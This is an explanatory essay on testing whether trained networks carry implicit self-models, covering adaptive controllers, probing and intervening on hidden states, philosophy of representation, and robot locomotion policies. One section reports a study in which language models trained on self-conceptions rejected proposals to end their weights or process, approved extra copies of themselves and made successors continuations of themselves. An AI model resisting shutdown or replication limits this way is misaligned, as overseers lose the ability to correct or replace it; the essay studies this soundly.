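# How to tell whether a trained network has an implicit self-model

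## What is being asked, with three small controllers as an example

A self-model is an internal representation of some property of the system that contains it, such as the length of a robot's legs or the strength of its motors. The system has to use this representation, and it has to be possible for the representation to be wrong. Engineers sometimes build a self-model into a machine on purpose. It is harder to tell whether a neural network has one when nobody built it in. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it does well at some task, such as walking or continuing a text, and the finished network may then cope with a weakened leg or take account of its own earlier moves. Training may have produced a self-model as a by-product, or it may have produced a habit that works without any representation of the leg, and the two can look exactly alike from outside.

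### Self-models that engineers build

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that inferred its own body plan. The robot had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its program started with no description of how the limbs connected. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt of its main body. A search program then generated 15 candidate body plans, each a small simulated robot, and adjusted them to reproduce the recording. A second search looked for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most. The robot performed that movement, and the first search used the new recording to improve the candidates. After 16 rounds, the program used the best candidate as a simulator to look for a way of walking. When part of a leg came off, the program restarted the cycle from the best candidate so far, arrived at a body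 plan with one shortened leg, and used it to find a different gait.

There is little doubt that the robot had a self-model, because its designers wrote a part of the program to hold one. They could also check the self-model by eye, which they gave as a reason for using simulated bodies instead of a neural network, whose correctness would have been hard to judge. A self-model is explicit if designers build it as a separate part or train it with its own objective.

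Designers still build them. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, describe a game-playing agent, made without neural networks, that works out which of its inputs belong to itself. The program picks the tenth of its inputs that change most and tests, for each one, whether the agent's last action helps to predict the input's next value. The measure is

log₂ [ P(next value | last value, last action) / P(next value | last value) ],

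averaged over several thousand steps. An average of 1 bit means that knowledge of the action roughly doubles the probability of the value that actually comes next, and an input that reaches this threshold counts as part of the agent. In the video game Pong the agent's own racket passes and the opponent's racket fails. The agent then chooses its actions with the help of the inputs that passed. The content of this self-model comes from experience, but Pivovarov and Shumsky had already made the place for it.

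A self-model can also be badly wrong while seeming fine. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built a model of a robot arm that contains, for every joint, the line in space around which the joint turns. The model produces a picture of the arm in any posture and predicts the position of its tip. For a simulated seven-joint arm, they compared two versions that differed only in those lines. The pictures were about equally good, but the average error in the tip's predicted position was 34.19 millimetres for one version and 2.49 for the other. This difference showed up only when the predictions were checked against where the arm actually went.

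Chen and Tan say that earlier visual self-models encode a robot's joints "implicitly". They mean that engineers trained the model to describe the robot, but nobody can read a joint axis off it. Such a model is still explicit by the definition above, because someone made it to be a self-model. An implicit self-model arises from training on some other task and has no dedicated part. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, observe that most work on robot self-modelling keeps the self-model separate from the rest of the controller. They looked for a self-model in controllers that have no such separate part.

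*From Prediction to Self* (2026) provides a smaller possible case, a minimal network whose only task is to predict its next observations. In one group of runs, the network's actions affected part of what it observed. In a control group, noise with the same statistics replaced the action. The experimenters then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. Prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8% of its baseline in the first group and to 57.2% in the second. The paper treats this gap as consistent with a learned distinction between changes the network causes and changes the world causes. It relies on further tests for the stronger claim that the hidden activations represent this distinction.

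### Reading and changing a hidden state

A policy is the trained function that turns what an agent observes and remembers into actions. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained policies to cross simulated houses without vision. At each step the agent receives the position of its goal and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started, and it moves forward 25 centimetres, turns by 10 degrees, or stops. The policy is a recurrent network, which combines the current observation with its own activations from the previous step, computes new activations, and picks an action from them. These activations are the network's hidden state, and they include whatever memory it carries from step to step. The hidden state consists of a few thousand numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

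To find out whether a property is recorded in the hidden state, an experimenter trains a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the property from that state. Wijmans and colleagues tested for collisions, which their agents had no sensor to detect. They recorded hidden states along with whether the last move had ended in a collision, then fitted a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off). The classifier could distinguish collisions from other moves in recordings that were not used to fit it. A feature of the hidden state that a probe picks out in this way is only a candidate variable, because the experimenter supplied the labels and fitted the probe, and the network itself may not use the information.

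An experimenter can address that doubt by intervening, which means changing the hidden state and watching what happens downstream. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody built a model of the game into the network. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents play better with extra computing time before they move, which looks like planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that complicated learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

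For each square of the board, a probe received the network's 32 activations at that square and had to output the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never". It scored each answer k as w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learned for that answer. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. The comparison matters because a probe with access to the board might have learned to solve the puzzle by itself.

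The intervention used the same weights. To push the network towards answer k at a square, the experimenters replaced g with g + w_k. They tested this in 200 levels where the agent would normally take a short path instead of a long one. They added the "never" weights along the short path and the weights for a direction leading onto the long one. With the change in the network's third layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when the experimenters added weights from randomly initialised probes. Making the agent push a box the long way round was harder. This worked 80.6% of the time against 4.1% in the third layer, and only 56.2% against 31.5% in the first. Bush and colleagues were studying planning, but the procedure isn't specific to plans.

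### Three proposed criteria

The procedure suggests three criteria for an implicit self-model when applied to a property of the network's own body, such as the strength of a motor. First, behaviour should be sensitive to the system's own state, so that when the motor changes, the commands change to suit it. Second, the hidden state should contain a variable from which a probe can decode the motor's strength. Third, control should depend counterfactually on that variable. If an experimenter set it to its weak-motor value while the real motor stayed strong, the network should issue commands suited to a weak motor.

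Showing that a variable is present in a network, the second criterion, does not show that the network uses it, the third. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that cues placed in language models' prompts changed the models' decisions, and that structure related to the cue could be recovered from the activations. Yet in the main analysis of three models, no method produced evidence of causal sensitivity to the cue that survived that method's control. Part of the explanation is that a method that searches for the most literal encoding of a cue tends to pick a place in the early layers, close to the cue's words, whether or not later layers use what is encoded there.

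Meeting all three criteria might not be enough to show that a network has a self-model. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, and some theorems suggest that an observer with enough freedom of interpretation can attribute a model to almost any system. Both problems are easier to address with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A cart and three ways to drive it

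A motor moves a cart along a line. If the cart is at position x and the controller issues the command u, the next position is

x' = x + g·u,

where g is the strength of the motor. The target is 0, and the cart starts at 8. The controller sees the cart's position but has no sensor for g.

Controller A always commands u = −0.5x. It has no memory and nothing in it ever changes.

Controller B keeps a number, g_est, which starts at 1. After each move, it sets g_est to the distance the cart moved divided by the command it had issued, then commands u = −0.5x/g_est. B can also output g_est when asked how far a command of 1 would move the cart.

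Controller C stores a number k, which starts at 0.5, and commands u = −kx. C doubles k whenever the last move shrank the distance to the target by less than half.

With a motor of strength 1, all three command −4 on the first step and the cart goes to 4. B divides the cart's movement, −4, by the command, −4, and keeps its estimate of 1. C measures that the distance has halved and leaves k unchanged. The three paths stay identical from there. With a motor of strength 0.5, all three again command −4 first, but the cart only reaches 6. A applies the same rule as before and commands −3. B divides the movement, −2, by the command, −4, stores 0.5, and commands −0.5 × 6/0.5 = −6. C measures that the distance shrank by a quarter, doubles k to 1, and also commands −6.

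| Controller | Path with g = 1 | Path with g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 |
| B | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| C | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 3, 1.5 |

On these two runs B and C match in every command as well as every position.

Control engineers have known both designs for a long time. B is a small example of indirect adaptive control, which estimates the machine's unknown parameters and then computes the controller from the estimate. C belongs with direct adaptive control, which adjusts the controller's own parameters. *The Rationale for Second Level Adaptation* (Narendra, Wang and Chen, 2015) says that system identification "is not involved" in the direct kind. In the paper's equations, the two kinds have update rules of nearly the same form, but different errors drive them. A direct scheme uses the gap between where the machine is and where it should be, while an indirect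 scheme uses the gap between where the machine is and where the current estimate predicted it would be.

C raises the gain until it is high enough, and *Distributed adaptive stabilization* (Sun, Rantzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a classic version of this method. The command is u = −k(t)·y(t), where y is the measured output and the gain k grows at the rate ‖y‖², so k grows quickly while the output is far from zero and hardly at all once it is close. For a suitable class of machines, this brings the system to rest with k settling at a finite value, and the controller never estimates a parameter of the machine.

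The same split appears in robots that recover from damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-modelling, where a robot uses its interactions with the world to determine a model of its own dynamics, from control-adaptation, where it finds a policy that works without first modelling itself. The researchers cut a soft robotic wrist with scissors and partly melted it. They needed self-modelling because they wanted the damaged wrist to keep estimating the forces acting on it, and a method that only repairs the policy doesn't provide that estimate. B has a similar advantage over C, because g_est provides information other than what to command next.

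That would seem to settle the matter in favour of B and against C, were it not for a piece of algebra in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). Take a machine whose output follows y(t+1) = −a·y(t) + u(t), with a unknown, and suppose the designer wants y(t+1) = −c·y(t). The right command is u(t) = −r·y(t) with r = c − a. An indirect controller would estimate a and then compute r. But the designer can also rewrite the machine's equation as

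y(t+1) = −c·y(t) + r·y(t) + u(t),

in which r itself is the unknown, and estimate that. The second stage disappears and the controller now adjusts its own gain directly. It holds no separate estimate of a, though anyone who knows c can recover a from r by subtraction. According to the textbook, several well-known controllers first presented as indirect turn out to be direct for exactly this reason.

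We can rewrite B's command in the cart example in a similar way. The command is −(0.5/g_est)·x, so if we call the fraction k, B commands −kx, just like C. In the run with the weak motor, B's fraction and C's k both go from 0.5 to 1. C is cruder than the textbook's rewritten controller, since it doubles k by rule and never predicts where the cart will land. Still, its k ended up at 1 because the motor was weak, and would have stayed at 0.5 with the stronger one.

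Engineers' terminology doesn't settle this. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2023) calls a self-tuning controller "explicit" if it first estimates the machine's parameters and "implicit" if it estimates the controller's parameters. These labels depend only on which parameters the algorithm estimates, so they don't establish whether an implicit self-tuner represents the machine at all, or whether its mechanism came from training or a designer.

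A designer put it in all three controllers, and the name g_est is a strong hint about B. A trained network would not come with such a hint. Suppose someone receives A, B and C as three networks with unlabelled activations and has to work out which of them has a model of its motor. They can watch the cart, fit probes to the hidden states and change those states.

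## State the claim before testing it

The claim "it has a model of its motor" could mean several things, and which of the controllers A, B and C satisfy it depends on the meaning. Before testing them as unlabelled networks, a tester needs to decide which property of itself the network might represent, what a variable would have to do to represent that property, and which result would show that the network has no such variable.

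### Which property

A self-model could concern any of several properties of a network. For a network that controls a machine, these include its body, its location and its future actions. For a language model, they include which facts it can recall and which text in its context it generated rather than the user. A network may represent one of these properties and none of the others. For example, a walking robot's hidden state could encode the length of its legs but not where it is in the room.

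Some properties make the claim almost impossible to refute. A policy's hidden state always carries information about the next action, so decoding that action with a probe is unsurprising. Whether the agent will push a box ten moves from now is a better property to test, because a network could act without deciding this in advance. Location raises a similar difficulty in the blind navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues, because a probe that recovers an agent's position may only be recovering one of the agent's inputs.

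Knowledge is harder to specify. Suppose an activation in a language model is high for questions the model then answers correctly. The activation might track what the model knows, or only how famous the subject is. A famous subject that the model is wrong about would distinguish the two, but experimenters will look for such cases only if they have stated which property they think the activation tracks. Other definitions of a self name no property. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, for instance, look for the part of a robot's controller that persists across tasks, which leaves open what that part represents.

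### From carrying information to representing

The fact that a cart has a weak motor implies nothing about its controller. A variable inside the controller carries information about the motor if learning the variable's value changes the probability that the motor is weak. This condition is easy to meet, and even controller A can meet it.

Suppose the motor has strength 1 or 0.5 with equal probability and the cart starts at 8. After one move the cart is at 4 or 6, so A's next command is −2 or −3. That command carries one bit of information, enough to identify the motor's strength. A probe fitted to A's activations at that moment would recover the strength without error, even though A never adapts.

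The result depends on the fixed starting point. If the cart starts at 8 or at 12 with equal probability, there are four cases:

| Start | Motor | A's second command | B's g_est | C's k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The command −3 now comes up half the time and leaves both motors equally likely, so A's command carries only half a bit on average. B's g_est and C's k still carry the full bit. Varying the situation therefore distinguishes A from B and C, but however much we vary it, it can't distinguish B from C on these two motors. If B represents its motor and C doesn't, the difference must be something other than information.

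### Where the information sits

Daniel Dennett's "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983) sorts information by the way a system contains it. Information is explicit if the system has a structured object that expresses it, such as a formula in some code, in a relevant place, and a mechanism for reading that object. Information is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. Information is tacit if it is built into the way the system works. For example, a pocket calculator gives correct sums without storing any statements about numbers.

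In B, g_est is close to explicit, since the rule for the next command reads it. Once g_est is 0.5, the fact that a command of 4 would move the cart by 2 is implicit. In A, the fact that the fraction 0.5 suits a motor of strength 1 is tacit at most. Activations are harder to classify because nobody has supplied a code in which they are formulas. "Implicit" means something different here than in "implicit self-model". A self-model that arose as a by-product of training could be explicit in Dennett's sense if later layers read it.

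David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that explicitness is a matter of degree, depending on how much computation the system needs to extract the information. The numeral 5 gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, although both determine it. The degree varies between systems, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 gets the answer from the root almost at once. In the cart example, an observer can recover the motor's strength from C's k with one division, 0.5/k, so the information is nearly explicit for the observer. C cannot extract it, because C never performs that division and has no later stage that could.

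Kirsh's measure also gives a reason to prefer simple probes. A typical network layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so the next layer could in principle use whatever a linear probe can read. A large probe may compute something that the network never does.

The distinction that best separates A from B comes from Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986). It starts with Dennett's anecdote about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no such goal appeared anywhere in it. Cummins describes several ways a system can have information without containing anything that stands for it. The information can lie in the flow of control. If a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, a program that is checking the capacitors has the information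 that the power supply is fine, even if no memory location records this. The information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" lead to a particular house only on certain streets, and nobody could work out the address from the directions alone.

Cummins then separates executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but it contains no representation of the rule "if pulled, stretch". Controller A is similar. Its rule halves the distance only when the motor has strength 1, so A "assumes" such a motor only in the sense that the rule needs one to work as intended. For knowledge or belief, Cummins requires a representation that exists in the running system, serves as a premise in reasoning, and can be revised in response to evidence. B's g_est meets all three conditions reasonably well. C also revises k in response to evidence,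 but nothing in C draws a conclusion from k.

### What the variable has to do

Philosophers who think that networks contain far fewer representations than researchers report would still want more than a number in the right place before calling it a representation. In "Demands on a representational theory", the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey compares representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. The spheres once explained why the stars kept their relative positions as they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system the stars stood still, so the spheres were unnecessary, but astronomers went on believing in them. Ramsey thinks that representations helped explain the mind in theories that treated it as a symbol processor, and that most theories built on neural networks still use the word even though representations no longer explain anything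 in them. He writes that the word has come to mean little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state.

His demand, now known as the job description challenge, is to say what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) describes Ramsey's main negative example, the receptor, a state that something in the environment reliably switches on. Immune systems respond reliably to infections, but few people would say that they represent them. If all we know about a variable found by a probe is that it goes up when a motor weakens, Ramsey would class it with relay switches. Ward notes that several philosophers consider this too quick, including Rupert, who accepts detectors as representations when they are embedded in a cognitive system. But even for these philosophers, whether a detector is a representation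 depends on the rest of the system, so a probe result alone is not enough for either side.

Ward focuses on what she calls directive states, which shape what a system does, rather than descriptive states, which carry information about the world. C's k looks directive. Unlike a descriptive representation, which can be true or false, a directive one is an instruction that the system carries out or fails to carry out. Ward adds that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A nerve cell that makes one muscle contract doesn't qualify, because it merely triggers the contraction. By that test k is doubtful too, because it fixes exactly one command for each position of the cart.

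Even if k passed, it would represent an instruction about how hard to push. A self-model has to be accurate or inaccurate about the system, and an instruction is neither. But some states may both instruct and describe, so k = 1 could mean both "push twice as hard" and "the motor is weak". We couldn't rule that out by looking at k alone. We would have to look at what else the system does with it.

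In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea derives content from use and success. He first identifies an outcome that the system produces reliably and that something like learning has stabilised because producing it was beneficial in the past. He then looks for internal states whose relation to the world, such as a correlation, helps the system produce that outcome. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains the success, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. This account suits trained networks well because training supplies a history of success and failure that the experimenter can inspect.

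The case that C contains a representation is stronger on Shea's account than on Ramsey's. A trained network with C's mechanism would reach the target quickly because its k is higher when the motor is weaker, and that correlation is not an accident. But k also correlates with the required gain, which seems to explain the success more directly, since the motor's strength matters to C only because it affects the gain required. On that reading, k represents the required gain. In B, g_est more plausibly represents the motor's strength, because B uses it both to work out where a command would take the cart and to choose a command.

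A system can also have a self-model and not use it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tested a learned self-model that predicted the consequences of interventions. In one condition, its predictions selected the action. In the other, the same predictions were present, but a random choice fixed beforehand determined the action. Decisions were better in the first condition, but a simpler method that stored the effects of single interventions and added them up did almost as well. Its average regret (the shortfall from the best available choice) was 0.286, compared with 0.261 for the self-model. The quality of the decisions alone would therefore have given little reason to infer a learned self-model.

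### The self as a fixed point of view

Suppose a policy steers a robot and represents everything relative to the robot's own position. The goal is five metres ahead and a wall is one metre to the left. When the robot moves forward one metre, the goal is four metres ahead. The robot's own position is always zero here. Because it never varies, it carries no information and can't be wrong, so the policy needs no self-model of its location, however well it navigates.

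John Perry's "Thought without Representation" (1986) begins with a human version of the case. Perry sees a cup of coffee, reaches out and drinks from it. To move his arm correctly, he must have learned how far the cup was from him, even though he was not in view himself. He answers that nothing in the mind has to stand for the perceiver, as long as the distance that matters is always the distance to the same person. He compares this to the inhabitants of an isolated place called Z-land. When they say that it is raining, they are talking about Z-land, but they have no name for it and don't need one. They would need a name if they began to compare their weather with other people's.

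Perry's point implies that a policy encoding everything relative to itself needs a marker for itself only when it must keep facts about itself separate from the same kind of facts about something else. Pivovarov and Shumsky's Pong-playing agent had to do this because there were two rackets on the screen, but a robot alone in a house does not.

Decoding with a probe can't show whether a policy represents the robot's position relative to its starting point or the starting point's position relative to the robot, because each can be computed from the other. Suppose the robot has rolled three metres forward and the policy tracks the starting point, now three metres behind. A probe trained to find the robot's position relative to the start will correctly output three metres ahead just by flipping the sign. If the robot has turned, the probe also has to correct for its heading.

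Christopher Peacocke's *The Mirror of the World* (2014) discusses subjects that perceive a world without representing themselves. Schellenberg's *De Se Content and De Hinc Content* (2016) describes Peacocke's three degrees of self-representation. A creature at Degree 0 can represent places around it, and even keep track of where it is on a map, without representing any place as its own. At Degree 1 it represents things as related to itself but has no concept of itself, and at Degree 2 it has that concept. Schellenberg illustrates the difference with maps that have no dot, an unlabelled dot, a dot with a name such as "Sam", a dot marked "here", or a dot marked "me". Only the map with the dot marked "me" represents the subject as itself.

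Peacocke and Schellenberg disagree about how much a creature can do with "here". In the passages Schellenberg quotes, Peacocke's Degree 0 creature drifts through nutritious liquid and releases chemicals when it is near danger, but makes no bodily movements. (A review of Peacocke's *The Mirror of the World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes such creatures as moving towards food, which is the ability in dispute.) Schellenberg argues that "here" is enough for intentional bodily action. In her view, a subject must represent the point from which it perceives and would act, along with directions such as up and left, but it need not represent that point as the place where *it* is.

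Both are writing about conscious subjects, but we can borrow the distinction without deciding whether a policy is conscious. If perception-guided movement required "me", every competent walking policy would have a self-model and no experiment could show otherwise. If Schellenberg is right, competent walking doesn't settle whether a policy has a self-model. Her view is safer to test under because it allows for finding that a policy has none.

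Peacocke also argues that if one of a creature's states represents a pond to its left and another represents the creature as running straight ahead, something has to register that both apply to the same creature. De sá Pereira (2016), who reports this argument in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, replies that the content could be "the pond is to the left of x", where nothing represents x and the content is true or false of whichever creature is in the state. He thinks we should attribute only this content if the evidence for self-representation is weak. If the evidence is strong, he thinks the creature has a primitive concept of itself, which it can combine with any property it can think about.

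I-free contents of this kind can be enough for much of what a policy with one body does. The policy can combine the pond's direction and the robot's motion in the same weighted sum without labeling either as the robot's own. Evidence that a policy has more than I-free contents would have to come from situations where that label matters, such as when it receives battery readings from several robots and must act on the reading from its own.

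None of this is evidence against self-models of other properties. The robot's position is zero by definition in coordinates centred on the robot, but its motor strength doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A policy without any marker for itself could still have a variable for motor strength that is sometimes wrong.

### Two working definitions

Researchers need definitions they can apply in experiments, and two from 2026 differ widely. In *From Prediction to Self*, Evan Ye counts a variable in a network's state as a self-representation if it is causal, readable and persistent. A variable is causal if its presence measurably improves the prediction of observations the network itself caused, readable if a linear probe can decode it, and persistent if it survives through the network's own dynamics without continued outside training. Ye requires readability because the network could account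 for its own actions in its predictions even when a probe of its state could not detect that it had recently acted.

B's g_est fits this definition fairly well. C's k is readable and persistent, but C makes no predictions for k to improve. The definition is weak in its use of "causal", which here concerns only prediction. A network could meet all three conditions without the variable ever influencing what it does, so the definition doesn't replace the third criterion of the previous section, that control should depend on the variable.

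The other definition comes from *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which defines a self-conception as a model's representation of what "I" refers to. The representation covers what the model identifies as itself and whether it judges that this thing survives various operations. Hao and Ho wrote five self-conceptions and trained each into five open-weight language models, using 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues per conception. The dialogues stated what the model is and when it ends. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

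They then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to permanently end one thing, such as the current parameters or the running process, and keep everything else the same. In another, they told the model that an identical deployment exists elsewhere and asked whether that deployment is itself. In a third, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to an identical deployment.

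| What "I" refers to | It ends when | Change in rejecting a proposal to end it | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by an identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: one exact set of parameters | no copy of those parameters exists | +45 points | 70% | 74% |
| Instance: this running process and its context | the process stops | +52 | 0% | 11% |
| Family: all versions and successors in a model series | the series has no members left | +27 | 39% | 74% |
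| Goal: the objective, whatever it is | no system pursues it | +8 | 80% | 95% |
| Preference: the model's stable preferences | nothing has those preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% |
| Models without this training | | | under 1% | 47% |

Of the 20 changes in protectiveness toward things a model had not learned to identify with, 14 were decreases, so the models did not become more protective of everything. The replacement scenario is the most informative because it separates concern for a particular copy from concern for whatever "I" refers to. Models trained on Weights resisted the deletion of their parameters when no copy would remain, but mostly accepted it when the same parameters ran elsewhere. If the replacement was an unrelated model, their approval fell to 18%, compared with 58% for models without the training. A habit of objecting to any proposal that mentions deleted parameters would not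 produce this pattern.

The trained conceptions also affected choices about copies and successors. Models without this training approved an extra copy of themselves, with no benefit to the task, 15% of the time. Models trained on the four conceptions that allow several selves at once approved it 42% to 53% of the time, and those trained on Instance approved it 24% of the time. When asked how to configure a more capable successor, models without this training made it a continuation of themselves in 4% of answers, compared with 43% to 48% for models trained on Family, Goal or Preference. The models were choosing between listed options in imagined situations, and none could copy anything. The results also come from a single training run for each model and conception.

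It is unclear whether such a language model has a self-model. Hao and Ho's definition mentions a representation, but their experiments measure only answers, not the hidden state. It is also unclear what would make a trained self-conception wrong. The same base model can learn to identify with its weights or with its goal, and no further fact about the network seems to settle which is correct. Once a model has a self-conception, its particular judgements can be wrong, as when a model that identifies with one running process calls a second process itself. Because the training consisted of statements about what the model is, any self-model it produced counts as explicit, even though the effect on choices was untrained.

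A 192-unit network with no language could satisfy Ye's definition but never Hao and Ho's. A language model might give perfectly consistent answers about what "I" refers to, even though nobody has found a variable in it that meets Ye's conditions. So if two papers report a "self-representation", one under each definition, they are reporting different things.

### A form for the claim

A claim that an experiment can test has four parts:

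- **Property:** the feature of the system in question, with the values it can take.
- **Variable:** the feature of the hidden state that represents the property, including where it is and how to read it.
- **Uses:** what the network does with the variable, preferably including something besides the behaviour that first suggested it.
- **Refuting result:** an observation, stated in advance, that would lead the experimenter to withdraw the claim.

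In the form for B, the property is how far a command of 1 moves the cart. B can't track the motor's strength separately, because it computes g_est by dividing the cart's movement by the command, and a sticky track that halved every movement would change g_est just as a weak motor does. The variable is g_est, and B uses it both to scale commands and to answer how far a command of 1 would move the cart. Suppose the cart is at 4 with a strong motor and an experimenter sets g_est to 0.5. The next command should change from −2 to −4, and the answer should change from 1 to 0.5. If either stays the same, the claim is false.

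For C, the experimenter could enter the same property with k as the variable. If scaling commands were the only use on the form, C would pass, because setting k to 1 at position 4 also changes the command from −2 to −4. But the claim fails as stated because no part of C uses k to predict where the cart will go, which is the second use on the form. It is still true that k sets how hard C pushes, but this narrower claim attributes only a control setting to C, not a self-model.

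Most trained networks can't answer questions about their motors, so the second use has to be some other behavior. A robot with a weakened leg could push harder with that leg and also avoid jumping a gap that it used to clear. If one variable controls both behaviors, and setting it to "weak" in a healthy robot makes the robot avoid an easy gap, that variable would be hard to describe as a gain. If the robot pushes harder but still jumps at gaps that are now too wide, the variable that controls the harder push is probably more like k.

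## Test whether behaviour depends on the network's own condition

Someone given controllers A, B and C without labels would probably start by watching the cart, because that requires no access to the activations. How much they could learn this way depends on whether the controller can directly sense a change in its motor and whether training included similar changes.

### Responding to a sensed state

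A robot that slows down when its battery gauge reads low is responding to its own condition. This is very weak evidence for a self-model, since an electric iron does much the same when its thermostat cuts the current to an overheated plate. Harvey observes in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* that people naturally explain a heating system by describing the thermostat as a little person who assesses the temperature and passes a message to a manager in the control box. Harvey accepts this as everyday explanation, but it is misleading when the question is how a mechanism produces something mental, because the description already assumes the mental part.

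Evidence for an implicit self-model must show something that training added between the network's inputs and its actions. A thermostat's reading does not qualify, because an engineer installed the sensor to measure the plate's temperature and the reading is an input to the controller. This is true even though the reading can be inaccurate and so could be said to misrepresent the temperature.

### Same observation, different history

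The evidence is stronger if a network acts differently in the same observed situation because something happened to its body earlier. Let π(a | o, h) be the probability that the policy π takes action a when its current observation is o and its history is h. The history consists of all earlier observations and actions in the run. Let h₁ be a history with a normal motor and h₂ a history with a weak one. The test compares π(a | o, h₁) with π(a | o, h₂), keeping o the same. If the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, we can measure the difference as

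D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | o, h₁) − π(a | o, h₂)|,

where the sum runs over all the actions. D is 0 if the policy behaves identically after both histories, and 1 if the two histories lead to entirely different actions.

After one move, the cart is at 6 whether it started at 12 with a motor of strength 1 or at 8 with a motor of strength 0.5, so the current observation is the same. A commands −3 both times, so D = 0. B and C command −3 after the first history and −6 after the second, so D = 1.

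The current observation can't explain this difference in action, and the network can access the past only through its hidden state, so the hidden state must differ between the two histories. But that difference may reflect where the cart started or which commands it received rather than the motor's strength. An experimenter can use many histories of each kind, so that the motor's strength is the only systematic difference. The change in action should also suit the weaker motor, since a policy might become erratic after an unusual experience.

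Reaching the target with a weak motor isn't enough to pass the test, because A also reaches it, slowly, without changing its rule. Similarly, a robot with a cautious, wide-legged gait might survive a motor failure without changing its gait.

Keeping the observation constant is harder with a real robot. A robot with a weak knee sags, and if its joint sensors detect the sag, a policy without memory can respond to it much as the iron responds to heat.

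### Robots trained on many bodies

Engineers have a practical reason to train policies that pass this test. They usually train walking policies in simulation, and a real robot's motors and weight never match the simulation exactly. If they vary the simulated body at random during training and don't describe it to the policy, the policy does best by adjusting to the effects of its own actions.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is an early example. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained the hand's policies only in simulation, with an algorithm that kept generating harder variations. Policies with memory showed signs of adapting during use, which the researchers called "emergent meta-learning".

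Two years later, Rapid Motor Adaptation gave this job to a separate part of a four-legged robot's controller. According to *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a review, the base policy receives eight numbers during training that summarise 17 properties of the simulation, including motor strength, friction and the height of the ground. The real robot can't measure these properties directly, so an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from past states and actions. In a test in *RMA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, the experimenters threw a 5-kilogram load onto the robot's back. The body dipped and recovered, and the robot kept stepping at roughly the same rhythm with higher torques. The paper plots two components of the estimate, and both jumped when the load landed and continued to reflect it afterwards.

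The estimate is a plausible self-model, though it mixes facts about the robot with facts about the ground. It isn't implicit, because the adaptation module is a dedicated part with its own training objective.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single policy without such a module on about 100,000 randomly generated robots. The robots had two or four legs, some with wheels, and none copied the exact parameters of a commercial model. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has the form

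π_θ(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the trained weights, s for the observed states and a for the actions. In practice its memory is limited. A six-layer version reaches back at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds for most earlier walking policies. In training, the policy made several attempts with the same body and kept its memory between them, and the objective was the total reward over all attempts. An early fall could therefore pay off if it helped the policy walk later.

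Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots that it had never controlled, in 1,000 environments each. The score is the distance covered towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, from the first step | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 |
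| Transformer that receives a description of the body but remembers only 64 steps | 0.78 |
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |

The policy given a description of its body did worse than LocoFormer, which had no description. On a two-legged robot without ankle joints, the first policy scored 0.07, while LocoFormer scored 0.87 at once and 0.96 after five seconds. Experience seems to have helped more than the description, although the two policies also differed in memory length. The policy trained on the test robot had the highest average score and the least need to adapt. It resembles A with a motor of strength 1, so a high score alone is little evidence of a self-model.

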